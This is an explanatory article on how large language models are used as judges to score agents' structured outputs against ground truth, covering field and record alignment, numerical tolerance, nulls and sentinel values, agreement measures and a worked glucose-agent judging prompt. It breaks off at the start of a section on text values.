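# Using a Large Language Model to Score Structured Agent Outputs Against Ground Truth

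## What does it mean for a language model to judge a structured output?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to instructions. An AI agent is an LLM with access to tools, such as a database or a code interpreter, that works through a task in several steps. Some agents return a structured output instead of prose, such as a dictionary, a table, or a set of records in JSON, a text format that names each value so other software can extract it. For example, *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami and colleagues, 2026) describes a glucose-data agent whose tools return small dictionaries of averages and day counts.

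A field is one named value in a structured output. A record is a group of fields that describe one thing, such as a table row or one day's measurements. A schema often defines the fields in advance. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from business documents, the schema gives each field a name, a type and a plain-language description. The system must return an explicit null for any field whose value is not in the document.

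Measuring how well an agent works requires a ground truth (also called a reference or gold answer), which is the answer that whoever evaluates the agent treats as correct. This answer can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, cites a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. A scorer compares the agent's output with the ground truth and returns verdicts on which parts agree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this component a "grader", and other authors call it a "verifier", "checker" or "evaluator".

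### Where literal comparison goes wrong

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for last quarter's revenue, the number of orders and the number of returned items.

```
ground truth:  {"total_revenue": 1234567.89, "orders": 412, "returns": 0}
agent output:  {"revenue": 1234568, "orders": 412, "returns": null}
```

A program that tests whether the two dictionaries are equal gives the agent zero, because they differ. A program that compares only fields with identical names gives it one out of three. It finds agreement on `orders`, treats `total_revenue` as missing and `revenue` as an extra, and marks `returns` as wrong. A bookkeeper would also accept `revenue` as a match for `total_revenue`, which makes two out of three, and would have a question about `returns`.

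The field names differ but plainly refer to the same quantity. Matching fields or records in the output to those in the ground truth is called alignment. The revenue figures differ by 11 cents, less than one part in ten million, which most people would accept. The largest numerical difference that still counts as agreement is called the tolerance. In *BADGER*, Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems when scoring the results of business database queries at the analytics firm Merkle. They also note that a database may return the same rows in a different order each time if the query has no explicit sort instruction.

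The null in `returns` is harder to judge. It could mean that nobody returned anything, in which case the agent is right but used an odd notation. It could also mean that the agent found no data on returns, in which case it failed to supply a figure that exists. Only a stated convention can settle which meaning applies, because both fit the two dictionaries. A null is a field that is present but explicitly marked as having no value, while an absent field does not appear in the output at all. Some systems instead write a sentinel value, an ordinary number such as -1 that by convention means "no data". All of these differ from a true zero, a measured result of zero, which is what the shop's ground truth contains.

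Such details can change published scores. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the test, including grading that penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the test was repaired and the model was given a less restrictive agent set-up. Anthropic does not report how much each change contributed, so the rounding problem accounts for an unknown part of the 53-point increase.

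What counts as agreement depends on the field, so scorers should not always be lenient. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), who built a separate benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, give the example of a loan contract. The contract's identifier must match exactly, since one wrong character points to another contract. The loan amount needs a tolerance. The borrower's name needs a comparison by meaning, because "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same company.

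### Rules, judges and hybrids

A rule-based scorer is ordinary code that compares two outputs by fixed rules and always returns the same verdict for the same input. The rules can be very strict. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) turned each row of a table of courses and grades into a single lower-case string, and counted the row as right only if the identical string occurred in the ground truth. Rules can also be more lenient. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, recommends parsing JSON before comparing it, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and using a tolerance for numbers. But code cannot recognise an equivalence that nobody wrote down. If a programmer lists only `revenue` as a synonym of `total_revenue`, the scorer will still reject an output that uses `sales_sum`.

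A judge is a language model instructed to compare an agent's output with the ground truth and return verdicts. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the general case as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the context that comes with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. For the shop, $x$ is the agent's dictionary, while $C$ holds the owner's question, the ground truth and the scoring rules. The judge sees nothing else. That restriction causes trouble when a verdict depends on facts outside the packet, as when an agent claims to have changed a file. It matters less here, because the correct answer is in the packet. The meaning of a null is an exception: if $C$ contains no rule for it, the judge has to guess.

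A hybrid scorer gives part of the comparison to a language model and the rest to fixed rules. In Serrao and colleagues' system, a model reads both result tables and returns a list of column renamings, the columns that identify each row and a suggested tolerance. Code then compares the cells. The code always gives the same result for the same renamings, but the model may propose different ones on another run, so the developers advise storing them with the score. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematical answers, describes applying the rules first and using a model only on the answers they reject, because the rules seldom accepted a wrong answer but often rejected a right one. Ferguson and colleagues instead divide the work by field. Their schema specifies the method for each field, such as exact match for a code and a language model for free text.

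Scoring with code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A language model judge can handle such answers, but it costs more and may change its verdict from one run to the next. Anthropic therefore advises using deterministic graders where possible and language models where necessary. The choice can also depend on how the agents behave. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) designed *ExCyTIn-Bench*, in which agents investigate simulated cyberattacks, to work with either string matching or a judge. They used a judge in their experiments because some agents ignored the answer template that string matching depends on, and they checked the judge's results by hand. Which kind of scorer is more accurate varies with the task and has to be tested.

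### Checking an answer and rating an answer

A language model that judges a structured output against a ground truth checks whether the two agree. For example, it has to determine whether two expressions of last quarter's revenue match, but not what the revenue was. This task is narrower than the more familiar ones of scoring a chatbot's reply out of ten or picking the better of two replies, where the judge has to decide what a good answer looks like.

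Both jobs grew out of the evaluation of generated text. According to You et al., people were the first standard, but human rating is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. Researchers then turned to automatic measures such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference, and to exact match for short factual answers. These measures scale well but handle paraphrase badly. Language models offered some of a human reader's flexibility at the speed of a program.

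*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. The models it tested are now outdated, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches its three methods: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with the help of a reference. GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human preferences between chat replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It did much worse on mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut it to 3, although the reference was only GPT-4's own solution, written beforehand without seeing the replies. The sample is tiny, but the large drop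 suggests that comparing a reply with a written answer is easier for a judge than working out the answer while reading the reply.

Reference-based judging can also score an answer as a whole. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a common metric for prose answers in which a model compares the answer with the reference twice, swapping their order the second time. Each time it returns 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment, and the two scores are averaged and rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75. For the shop owner's dictionary, the useful information is which of the three fields was wrong, and a single score would hide it. Judging a structured output usually means giving one verdict per field or record and then combining them.

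### Measures of agreement

Six measures recur in this literature, and one small table of results is enough to compute all six. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tested an automatic detector, which relied partly on a language model, on 100 responses. The detector had to mark every response that declined to commit to an answer. It marked 43 responses, the majority of human annotators marked 33, and 30 of these were the same. The detector therefore marked 13 responses that the majority had not, and missed 3 that the majority had marked. Neither marked the other 54.

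| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the detector's marks that people confirm | 30/43 = 0.70 |
| Recall | Share of the people's marks that the detector finds | 30/33 = 0.91 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | Another name for recall, usual in medicine | 30/33 = 0.91 |
| Specificity | Share of responses unmarked by people that the detector also leaves unmarked | 54/67 = 0.81 |
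| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.66 |

Kappa needs a little more explanation. The detector and the people agreed on 84 responses of 100. But two parties who marked 43% and 33% of the responses at random would also agree fairly often, with probability 0.43 × 0.33 + 0.57 × 0.67 = 0.524. Kappa is the observed agreement $p_o$ minus this chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most that was left to gain:

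$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.524}{1 - 0.524} = 0.66$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters because raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. If 90 of 100 agent outputs are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with human reviewers 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Serrao and colleagues use a common set of labels in which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 or higher is "substantial". These labels are a convention, and a judge with "substantial" agreement can still be wrong too often for a given purpose.

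Evaluators apply these measures at two levels. Precision, recall and F1 usually compare the agent's output with the ground truth. If the ground truth has 10 values and the agent returns 8, of which 6 are correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Sensitivity, specificity and kappa usually compare the scorer's judgments with those of human reviewers. Sensitivity is then the share of correct outputs that the scorer accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects.

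### The trouble with "false positive"

A false positive is a positive result that should have been negative, so its meaning depends on what an author counts as positive. Papers on data extraction count the agent's values as positives. For Ferguson and colleagues, a false positive is a record in the agent's output that has no counterpart in the ground truth. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* applies the term to any output row absent from the ground truth, so a row with a single wrong grade produces both a false positive and a false negative, because the correct row is missing.

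Papers on LLM judges disagree about which verdict counts as positive. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, a false positive is an incorrect solution that the judge accepts, and Gupta and Joshi define it the same way. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite definition. Its judges flag replies from educational chatbots and similar tools when they look faulty, and a false positive is a needless flag. Reviewers confirmed 24 of 4,002 flags on a test set, a precision of 0.6%; after the team recalibrated the judges, reviewers confirmed 43 of 88, or 49%. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also uses "false positive" to mean that the judge flagged a correct answer. A reader who applies the first definition to these last two papers will mistake an overly strict judge for a lenient one.

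Using a separate name for each event avoids this. The agent makes an omission when it gives no value but the ground truth has one, and it produces a spurious value when it gives a value but the ground truth has none. If both have a value and the two disagree, the agent's value is wrong. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) draws the same three-way distinction under the names incompleteness, hallucination and incorrectness. These errors can differ considerably in severity. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), which deals with heart examinations, ranks a measurement that the model invented as worse than one that it missed.

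A scorer makes a false pass when it accepts a wrong value and a false fail when it rejects a right one. Rejecting the shop's 1,234,568 over an 11-cent difference is a false fail. Accepting null for the returns is a false pass if the task's convention reserves null for "not known", but it is correct if the convention lets null mean "none".

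## How does a complete judging prompt work, step by step?

Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as the judge to score CGM-Agent, their glucose-data agent, and published the judge's full prompt. The prompt covers every problem in the shop owner's dictionary: different field names, small numerical differences, and a missing value that may or may not mean zero.

### What the judge scores

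A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a wearable sensor that records a person's glucose level every few minutes. CGM-Agent answers questions about these records in three stages. In the first, a language model decides whether glucose data can answer the question and rewrites the question with exact dates and measures. In the second, the model calls functions from a Python toolkit, which run on the user's device, and returns a dictionary of results, the only output the judge scores. The third stage turns the dictionary into a readable reply.

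The benchmark has 4,180 questions about the records of 19 people. Templates produced 2,470 of them, such as a request to compare average glucose between two periods. The other 1,710 came from 30 questions that three CGM users asked in interviews, which the team repeated with different people, dates and thresholds. Of these, 513 cannot be answered from glucose data, such as whether splitting insulin doses reduces the total. The agent should refuse them in its first stage, and they never reach the judge. Another 399 asked about behaviour that the sensor does not record, so the team replaced them with questions that can be answered from glucose data. For example, a question about exercise became a comparison of glucose between 5 and 7 p.m. with the rest of the day. The judge therefore receives 2,470 template questions and 1,197 from users.

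For each question, the team specified which toolkit functions to call and with what settings, ran them on the person's data, and stored the output as the ground truth. This prevents annotators from making arithmetic mistakes and lets anyone with the toolkit regenerate the answers. But people still chose which functions to run, and a reasonable person might have chosen others.

The agent has the same toolkit, so calling the right function on the right dates should return exactly the number in the ground truth. A small discrepancy therefore probably comes from rounding or a slightly different time window, and the judge cannot distinguish between the two.

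### The inputs

The judge receives the question, the ground truth dictionary, the agent's dictionary, and an optional list of required fields. Both dictionaries are nested. The outer key is a date, a date range, or a list of dates, and it maps to named measures and their values.

The judge receives neither the glucose readings nor the agent's function calls, so it calculates precision by counting fields. Cui and colleagues instead define precision as the share of the agent's function calls that match the reference calls. The two results can differ because one call can produce several fields. The toolkit's averaging function, for example, returns one value for all recorded days and another for the days on which the person wore the sensor long enough.

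### The rules

**Matching by concept.** The judge must pair fields that mean the same thing, whatever their names. The prompt gives one example, "avg bg" and "mean blood glucose", and no list of synonyms. It also has no rule for pairing dates, so the judge must decide whether a range and a list of the same days are equivalent. Loose matching can pair fields that mean different things. In an example from the paper, a person's average time in range (the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL) is 72% over the days with enough data and 76% over all recorded days. The two fields have similar names, and a judge that pairs one with the other will mark a correct value as wrong.

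**Missing fields.** If the ground truth is -1, the sentinel value for "no data", and the agent's dictionary lacks the field, the judge should return a match, because both are taken to mean that there is no data. If the ground truth has a real value and the agent gives none, the judge should return a mismatch. The prompt labels this a false negative, but this report calls it an omission.

The first of these rules is generous because the judge gives credit for an omitted field whether the agent found no data or forgot the field.

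**Numerical tolerance.** Two values match if they are within ±1%. The prompt does not specify whether this means 1% of the true value or one percentage point, which matters when the measure is itself a percentage.

The number 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", because the agent's instructions require numbers even for yes-or-no questions. A 0 in the dictionary can also mean "none" or, under the next rule, "no data".

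For wear time (the share of a period in which the sensor was recording), 0 is equivalent to the sentinel value, -1, because both imply that there is no data. The two values differ for event counts and time in range, because a day without low glucose is not the same as a day without measurements. The rule does not mention averages, but a judge that applies the ordinary tolerance would treat a mean glucose of 0 as different from -1.

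**Required fields.** If the list of required fields has entries, the judge evaluates only those fields and ignores any extras. If the list is empty, the judge evaluates every field in the ground truth. The filter is mainly for users' questions, where an agent may reasonably add unrequested information. It is unclear whether ignored extras still count toward the agent's total number of fields, which would lower precision.

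### The output

The judge returns a dictionary with three kinds of content. The first is the number of fields in the ground truth, in the agent's output and in both. The second is two lists of unmatched fields, one for fields found only in the ground truth and one for fields found only in the agent's output. The third is a field-by-field comparison of the values.

Some of the judge's output is redundant, so a few lines of code can check it for miscounts. The ground truth count should equal the overlap plus the number of items in the first list, and the agent's count should equal the overlap plus the number of items in the second.

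### A two-day record, scored by hand

Suppose a user wore the sensor on day 1 but not on day 2, and asks about both days. The list of required fields is empty. The numbers below are invented.

```
ground truth:
  day 1: {"mean_glucose": 152.0, "time_in_range": 70.5, "low_events": 0}
  day 2: {"wear_time": -1, "low_events": -1, "mean_glucose": -1}

agent output:
  day 1: {"avg bg": 153.1, "time_in_range": 71.4, "low_events": 0}
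  day 2: {"wear_time": 0, "low_events": 0}
```

Taking the tolerance as 1% of the true value, the rules give these verdicts:

| Day | Field | Truth | Agent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean glucose | 152.0 | 153.1 | Match | Same concept; the difference is 1.1 and the limit 1.52 |
| 1 | Time in range | 70.5 | 71.4 | Mismatch | The difference is 0.9 and the limit 0.705 |
| 1 | Low-glucose events | 0 | 0 | Match | Both report a true zero |
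| 2 | Wear time | -1 | 0 | Match | For wear time, both mean "no data" |
| 2 | Low-glucose events | -1 | 0 | Mismatch | For events, "no data" differs from "none" |
| 2 | Mean glucose | -1 | absent | Match | An absent field matches -1 |

Four of the six verdicts are matches, but that does not settle the score. Value accuracy is the share of compared values that match, and the prompt does not specify whether the judge compares a value that the agent never gave. If the absent mean glucose counts as part of the overlap, value accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. If it doesn't, only five fields have two values to compare, and value accuracy is 3/5, or 0.60. (If 1% means one percentage point, time in range also matches, and the two results become 5/6 and 4/5.)

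Neither choice fits the rest of the output. If the judge includes the absent field and reports an overlap of 6, precision is 6/5, which is impossible, since the agent returned only five fields. If it reports an overlap of 5, precision is 5/5, but the counts add up only if the absent field goes on the list of fields that the agent lacks. The prompt labels that list as false negatives, so the field is both a match and an error, and recall falls to 5/6. A judge could also leave the field out of every count, and nothing in the prompt prevents it from choosing differently on different questions.

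The record also shows that the generous rule for missing fields can reward an agent for leaving out a day. If the agent had returned nothing for day 2, all three fields for that day would have counted as matches. Its value accuracy would have been 5/6 with the absent fields included and 2/3 without them, higher than its actual score in both cases. The agent deserves to lose some credit for reporting that there were no low-glucose events on a day when nobody measured. But an agent that skipped the day by accident would get the same credit as one that checked and found no data.

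How often this happens depends on the person. The 11 people with type 1 diabetes have no missing days in their records, while the eight with type 2 have up to 153. Besides missing days, the agent must also return -1 for any question that requires a log of insulin, food or sleep, and the templates deliberately include some of these.

A separate label for the doubtful case removes the ambiguity. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check details that language models had extracted from old animal-study reports at the drug companies Bayer and Roche. Three of the judge's labels grade a value as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The others cover missing values, and one of them applies when the reference has no value and the model extracted nothing. That case counts as a true negative. True negatives do not enter precision or recall,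 so the absent mean glucose would drop out of both. Any extracted value counts as a false positive when the reference has none, so the agent would lose credit for the other zeros on day 2, including its wear time of 0.

### How Cui and colleagues checked the judge

The team scored 40 randomly selected samples by hand and compared the results with the judge's. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the judge's score and the reviewer's on each sample, was about 0.05 for precision and 0.04 for recall. The team describes this as high alignment with human judgment.

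The figures are encouraging, but a mean error of 0.05 could come from 40 samples that were each off by 0.05, or from 38 perfect ones and two that were completely wrong. The mean also doesn't show whether the judge tends to be too strict or too lenient. Errors in both directions would largely cancel over thousands of questions, but a consistent bias would not. Some of the differences between agents are no larger than the judge's error. On the template questions, for example, Gemini 3.0 Pro had a precision of 0.92 and the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash 0.89. Gemini 3.0 Pro was also the judge, and the paper does not report the judge's error separately for each agent.

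The sample is also small. Its 40 outputs are about 0.2% of the 20,805 in the main results, for which six models answered the template questions and five answered the users' questions.

The biggest gap is that the paper gives no error figure for value matching, even though its headline result is that the best agents reach 94% value accuracy on template questions. It gives none for the missing-data rules either. Precision and recall depend on which fields the judge pairs up, so a judge could pair fields correctly and still misapply the tolerance or confuse -1 with 0. A random sample of 40 may contain few cases where those rules matter.

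The check is now harder to repeat on the same judge. According to Google's release notes (2026), the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was shut down on 9 March 2026, and the old model name now points to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Cui and colleagues published their paper in a conference volume that July, after the shutdown. Anyone who runs the prompt under the old name is using a different judge, and the figures of 0.05 and 0.04 may not apply to it.

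### When the ground truth allows only one reading

Even a judge that follows every rule can mark a good answer wrong. One of the paper's examples is the question "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" An agent could reasonably reply with the day's average and time in range, point out a sharp drop in the afternoon, or draw a graph. But the ground truth contains only one interpretation of each question, which the authors, including diabetes experts, chose by discussion. An agent that picks a different interpretation loses precision and recall.

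Vague times cause the same problem for values. If the ground truth defines "this afternoon" as 12:00 to 17:00 and the agent uses 13:00 to 18:00, the averages will differ, probably by more than 1%. The prompt includes the question, so the judge might recognize that both readings are fair. But its instructions are to compare two dictionaries, and they don't allow for a defensible alternative.

Cui and colleagues argue that their scores on users' questions therefore understate how useful the agent is. One of their side experiments gives this some support. They let the agent ask a clarifying question before answering, such as which hours the user means by "dawn", on 63 ambiguous questions for each of four people. Average F1 rose by 5.5 percentage points and value accuracy by 4.3, although F1 fell for one of the four. A simulated user with access to the templates behind the questions gave the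 replies, so they could steer the agent towards the interpretation in the ground truth. The experiment suggests that ambiguity lowers the agent's scores, but it doesn't show that all the remaining errors are harmless.

### Prompts that return a single score

Tan, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *HYVE*, describe a system at the network company Cisco that reorganises large blocks of machine data before a language model reads them. To score structured answers, they prompt GPT-4.1, as the judge, to give one whole number from 1 to 5 and a short justification, rather than a result for each field.

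This judge receives the ground truth, the agent's output and a schema. It first parses the output as JSON and gives a score of 1 if parsing fails. It then checks the output against the schema, and any violation limits the score to 2. Next, it compares only the fields that appear in the ground truth. Numbers must be exactly equal, and strings must be identical apart from surrounding spaces. Lists of data must have the same items in the same order. Only free text and lists of reasoning steps may differ in wording, if the facts are the same.

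Under these rules, only one of the six fields in the two-day record passes, the low-glucose events on day 1. "avg bg" fails because the prompt doesn't tell the judge to match names by concept, and 71.4 fails because the prompt sets no tolerance. Both values on day 2 fail because 0 does not equal -1, and the missing mean glucose fails because the field has to exist. The likely score is 2, which the prompt reserves for valid JSON with "major mismatches". The prompt sets no numerical boundary between 2 and 3, so a lenient judge might give a 3, for "some fields correct" with notable errors.

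Strict equality suits Cisco's data better than it would suit glucose averages, because many of the fields are identifiers, such as a network's number. It is less clear why a language model should check whether the output is valid JSON and fits the schema, since ordinary code can do both without error. Tan and colleagues count a score of 2 or lower as a failure, so the boundary between 2 and 3 affects the failure rate they report for unaided GPT-4.1, which was 30.6% of 700 samples. They report no human check of the judge's scores.

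*WorldDB* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI agents, uses a judge that returns only "correct" or "wrong". The paper argues that a longer output creates more opportunities for errors when software reads the verdict, and that extra fields would not change whether an answer passes. The prompt tells the judge to mark "I don't know" as correct if the reference states that the information is missing, and as wrong if the reference has a concrete answer.

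One verdict is enough for an answer with a single key fact, but the longer output is more practical for a dictionary. A team that has stored the field-by-field comparisons can change a rule and recompute the scores without running the judge again. For example, it could switch the two-day record from 3/5 to 4/6. If it had stored only a score of 2 out of 5, it would need a new judgment.

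## How does a judge match fields and records by meaning?

A judge must align fields and records before comparing their values. If it pairs the wrong ones, it compares values that describe different things, and those verdicts don't show whether the output is correct.

### Field names

Cui and colleagues' prompt includes "avg bg" as an alias for "mean blood glucose". This alias is harmless for a single day because a day has only one average glucose level.

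Averages over several days are riskier to match. For example, the toolkit reports two averages for time in range (TIR). `avg_TIR_all` is 76% and covers all recorded days, while `avg_TIR_sufficient_weartime` is 72% and covers only days with sufficient wear time (at least 70% of the day). If an agent shortens either name to "average TIR", the judge can't tell from the name which average the agent reported.

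If both dictionaries contain both averages, a judge that pairs each average with the wrong one in the other dictionary reports two errors in a perfect output. The distinction also matters to the user. The two averages were 86% and 78% the previous week, so time in range fell 10 points by one measure and 6 by the other.

This mistake would be easy to miss in testing. The people with type 1 diabetes in the benchmark are missing at most 2.4% of their glucose readings, so their two averages should usually be close. Some of those with type 2 are missing up to 86%, and a judge that confuses the averages would probably make most of its scoring errors on them.

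A prompt can allow different names but require the same quantity. In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that combines database queries with web searches, and used a judge to compare its result tables with the correct ones. They instructed the judge to ignore column names and inessential extra columns. But if the question calls for a group average, an average over a different group is wrong, even when the top entries and their raw scores match. An equivalent rule for glucose data would allow different names but require the values to cover the same days.

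Software can also match names without a judge. In *STED and Consistency Scoring*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) split a name such as `userName` into words and convert it to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then looks for the one-to-one pairing of names with the smallest total mismatch. If both dictionaries contain both time-in-range averages under recognisable names, the algorithm should pair each average with its counterpart. If the agent returns only one, the algorithm may pair it with the wrong average, because the names share most of their words.

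A scorer can also ignore names and match columns by their contents. The official scorer for Spider 2.0-lite, a database benchmark that Yoon and colleagues also use, checks whether each correct column has the same values as some column in the agent's table. The agent therefore loses no points for an odd column name. However, the wrong column can match by coincidence. If a shop had 412 orders and 412 customers, an agent asked for the number of orders would pass even if it returned only the number of customers.

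### Records in a list

When the output is a list of records, the judge must also decide which record in the output corresponds to which in the ground truth. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a large table from the web. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

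For each task, the team chose a primary key in advance, meaning a column or combination of columns that identifies each row. For the concerts it is the date. The scoring then has five steps:

1. **Syntax check.** Code tries to read the agent's answer as a table. If it can't, the score is zero.
2. **Column mapping.** A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, receives the agent's column names and the correct ones, and returns a dictionary that translates the former into the latter. Serrao and colleagues' system does something similar with its column renamings. If the columns still don't correspond, the score is again zero.
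3. **Key mapping.** Code removes stray spaces and standardises special characters. The model then translates the agent's key values in the same way as the column names, so that two spellings of one key become identical.
4. **Join.** Code pairs the rows that have the same key. A correct row without a partner is missing, and an agent's row without a partner is spurious.
5. **Cell comparison.** Within each pair, the scorer compares the cells by the method assigned to their column. The options are exact match, approximate match for numbers, date match, web address match, and a judge.

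In the concert task, the date, tour name and country must match exactly. A judge compares the cities and venues, and accepts a value that means approximately the same as the correct one or refers to the same place. It grades a whole column at once, scoring each pair 0 or 1.

This pipeline gives the model small, well-defined tasks and uses code for the rest. It agreed with human graders about 98% of the time, but that figure covers the whole pipeline and doesn't measure how often the mapping fails. Its weakness is that a row can't be matched if its key is wrong. If an agent dates the first concert 5 February 2010 instead of 4 February and gets everything else right, the row counts as both missing and spurious, and its four correct cells are never compared.

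Ferguson and colleagues' *ExtractBench* does not need a key. The scoring methods in its schema, which an annotation called `evaluation_config` sets for each field, include one for whole lists:

| Kind of field | Scoring method |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and codes | Exact match |
| Units and fixed categories | Match that ignores capital letters |
| Text with likely typing errors | Similarity based on the number of character edits |
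| Free text | Judge |
| Counts | Exact number |
| Amounts | Number within a tolerance |
| Lists of records | Alignment by a judge |

An annotation can also contain extra instructions for the judge, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent. This lets a lawyer or accountant change what counts as correct without editing the scoring code.

To align the agent's list with the ground truth, the judge receives the schema for one record, both lists, and the scoring criteria for each field. It returns the matched pairs, the correct records that the agent missed, and the agent's spurious records. These three groups determine the list's precision, recall and F1. The scorer then applies the field rules to each matched pair. If a record contains another list, such as the athletes in a race, the process repeats for that list.

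Because this judge sees whole records, it could pair the two February concerts by their city and venue, and the field rules would then report a single wrong date. The drawback is that the values being tested also affect which records the judge compares. If an agent gets most of a record wrong, the judge may not match it to the ground-truth record, and may report one missed record and one spurious record instead of several wrong values.

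### How one wrong pair produces several false errors

Suppose the shop owner asks for a list of three orders. The numbers below are invented.

| Record | Customer | Date | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | J. Martin | 3 May | 2 | 48.00 |
| True 2 | J. Martin | 9 May | 5 | 131.50 |
| True 3 | S. Lee | 12 May | 1 | 57.00 |
| Agent A | Joan Martin | 9 May | 5 | 131.50 |
| Agent B | Joan Martin | 3 May | 2 | 48.00 |
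| Agent C | S. Lee | 12 May | 1 | 75.00 |

The agent made one mistake, reversing two digits in Lee's total. It also listed Martin's orders in reverse order, which doesn't matter. If the judge accepts "Joan Martin" for "J. Martin" and pairs record 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C, 11 of the 12 fields are correct.

Suppose the judge relies on the customer's name and the position in the list, and pairs 1 with A and 2 with B. The date, number of items and total disagree in both pairs, which adds six false fails. The score drops from 11/12 (0.92) to 5/12 (0.42).

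Either alignment produces three matched pairs and no missed or spurious records, so list-level precision, recall and F1 are all 1 and would not reveal the problem.

Code can find the better alignment by counting how many fields disagree in each possible pair:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| True 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| True 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The correct alignment has a total of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 disagreement, while the crossed one has 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest total without trying every combination. Wang and colleagues use it for list items as well as field names, with a cost based on similarity instead of a simple count. They write the problem as

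$$\min_{\pi}\left(\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} d(i,j) + \sum_{i\notin\pi}\gamma_{\text{del}}(i) + \sum_{j\notin\pi}\gamma_{\text{ins}}(j)\right)$$

where $\pi$ is a set of pairs, $d(i,j)$ is the difference between items $i$ and $j$, and each $\gamma$ is the cost of leaving an item without a partner.

It is unclear how often judges mix up records. In *ExtractBench*, 90% of the outputs for sports results were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues explain that scoring whole lists penalises structural differences in the nested athlete records, even when most individual values are right. They don't report the judge's alignment errors, which could account for some of the failures.

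### Duplicates and long lists

Suppose the agent had returned the 9 May order twice and left out the 3 May order. If several of the agent's records can match the same true record, both copies count as correct, and precision is 3/3 despite the duplicate. With one-to-one matching, only one copy can match and the other is spurious, so precision falls to 2/3. Recall is 2/3 in both cases.

The *WideSearch* mapping prompt does not forbid translating two of the agent's keys into the same correct key, and an ordinary join would then pair both rows with that key. The paper does not describe a rule for this case. *ExtractBench* states that its matcher handles duplicates but does not explain how.

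One-to-one matching can also pair records that don't belong together. If every record must have a partner, the spare copy of the 9 May order is matched with the 3 May order, and the scorer reports three wrong values instead of a missing record and a spurious one. The $\gamma$ terms in the formula, which set the penalty for leaving a record unmatched, can prevent this. The forced pair has three disagreements, for a total penalty of 3. If the penalty for each unmatched record is 1, leaving both unmatched totals only 2, so the algorithm doesn't pair them. If it is 2, the total is 4 and the algorithm pairs them.

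A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the matcher processes long lists in batches. The research papers in *ExtractBench* have about 310 list items each on average, largely because of their citations. If the lists are split carelessly, a record and its counterpart can end up in different batches. Suppose the agent returns 100 correct orders from newest to oldest, while the ground truth lists them from oldest to newest. If the scorer compares the first 50 with the first 50 and the last 50 with the last 50, neither batch contains a true pair, so precision and recall are both zero even though every order is correct.

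Sorting both lists by date would fix this example. If there is no reliable field to sort by, the scorer can compare each batch of the agent's records with the entire ground truth, but it must then check that it hasn't matched records from two batches to the same true record. Wong and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the mapping model only the key column, which for the concerts means 533 dates instead of 2,665 cells.

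Whatever method a team uses, a short program can check that the judge's alignment includes every record exactly once, either in a pair or as missed or spurious. This check catches duplicates and forgotten records but not crossed pairs. To find crossed pairs, the program can swap the partners of two pairs and test whether the number of disagreements falls, as it does from 7 to 1 in the orders above.

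### Text values

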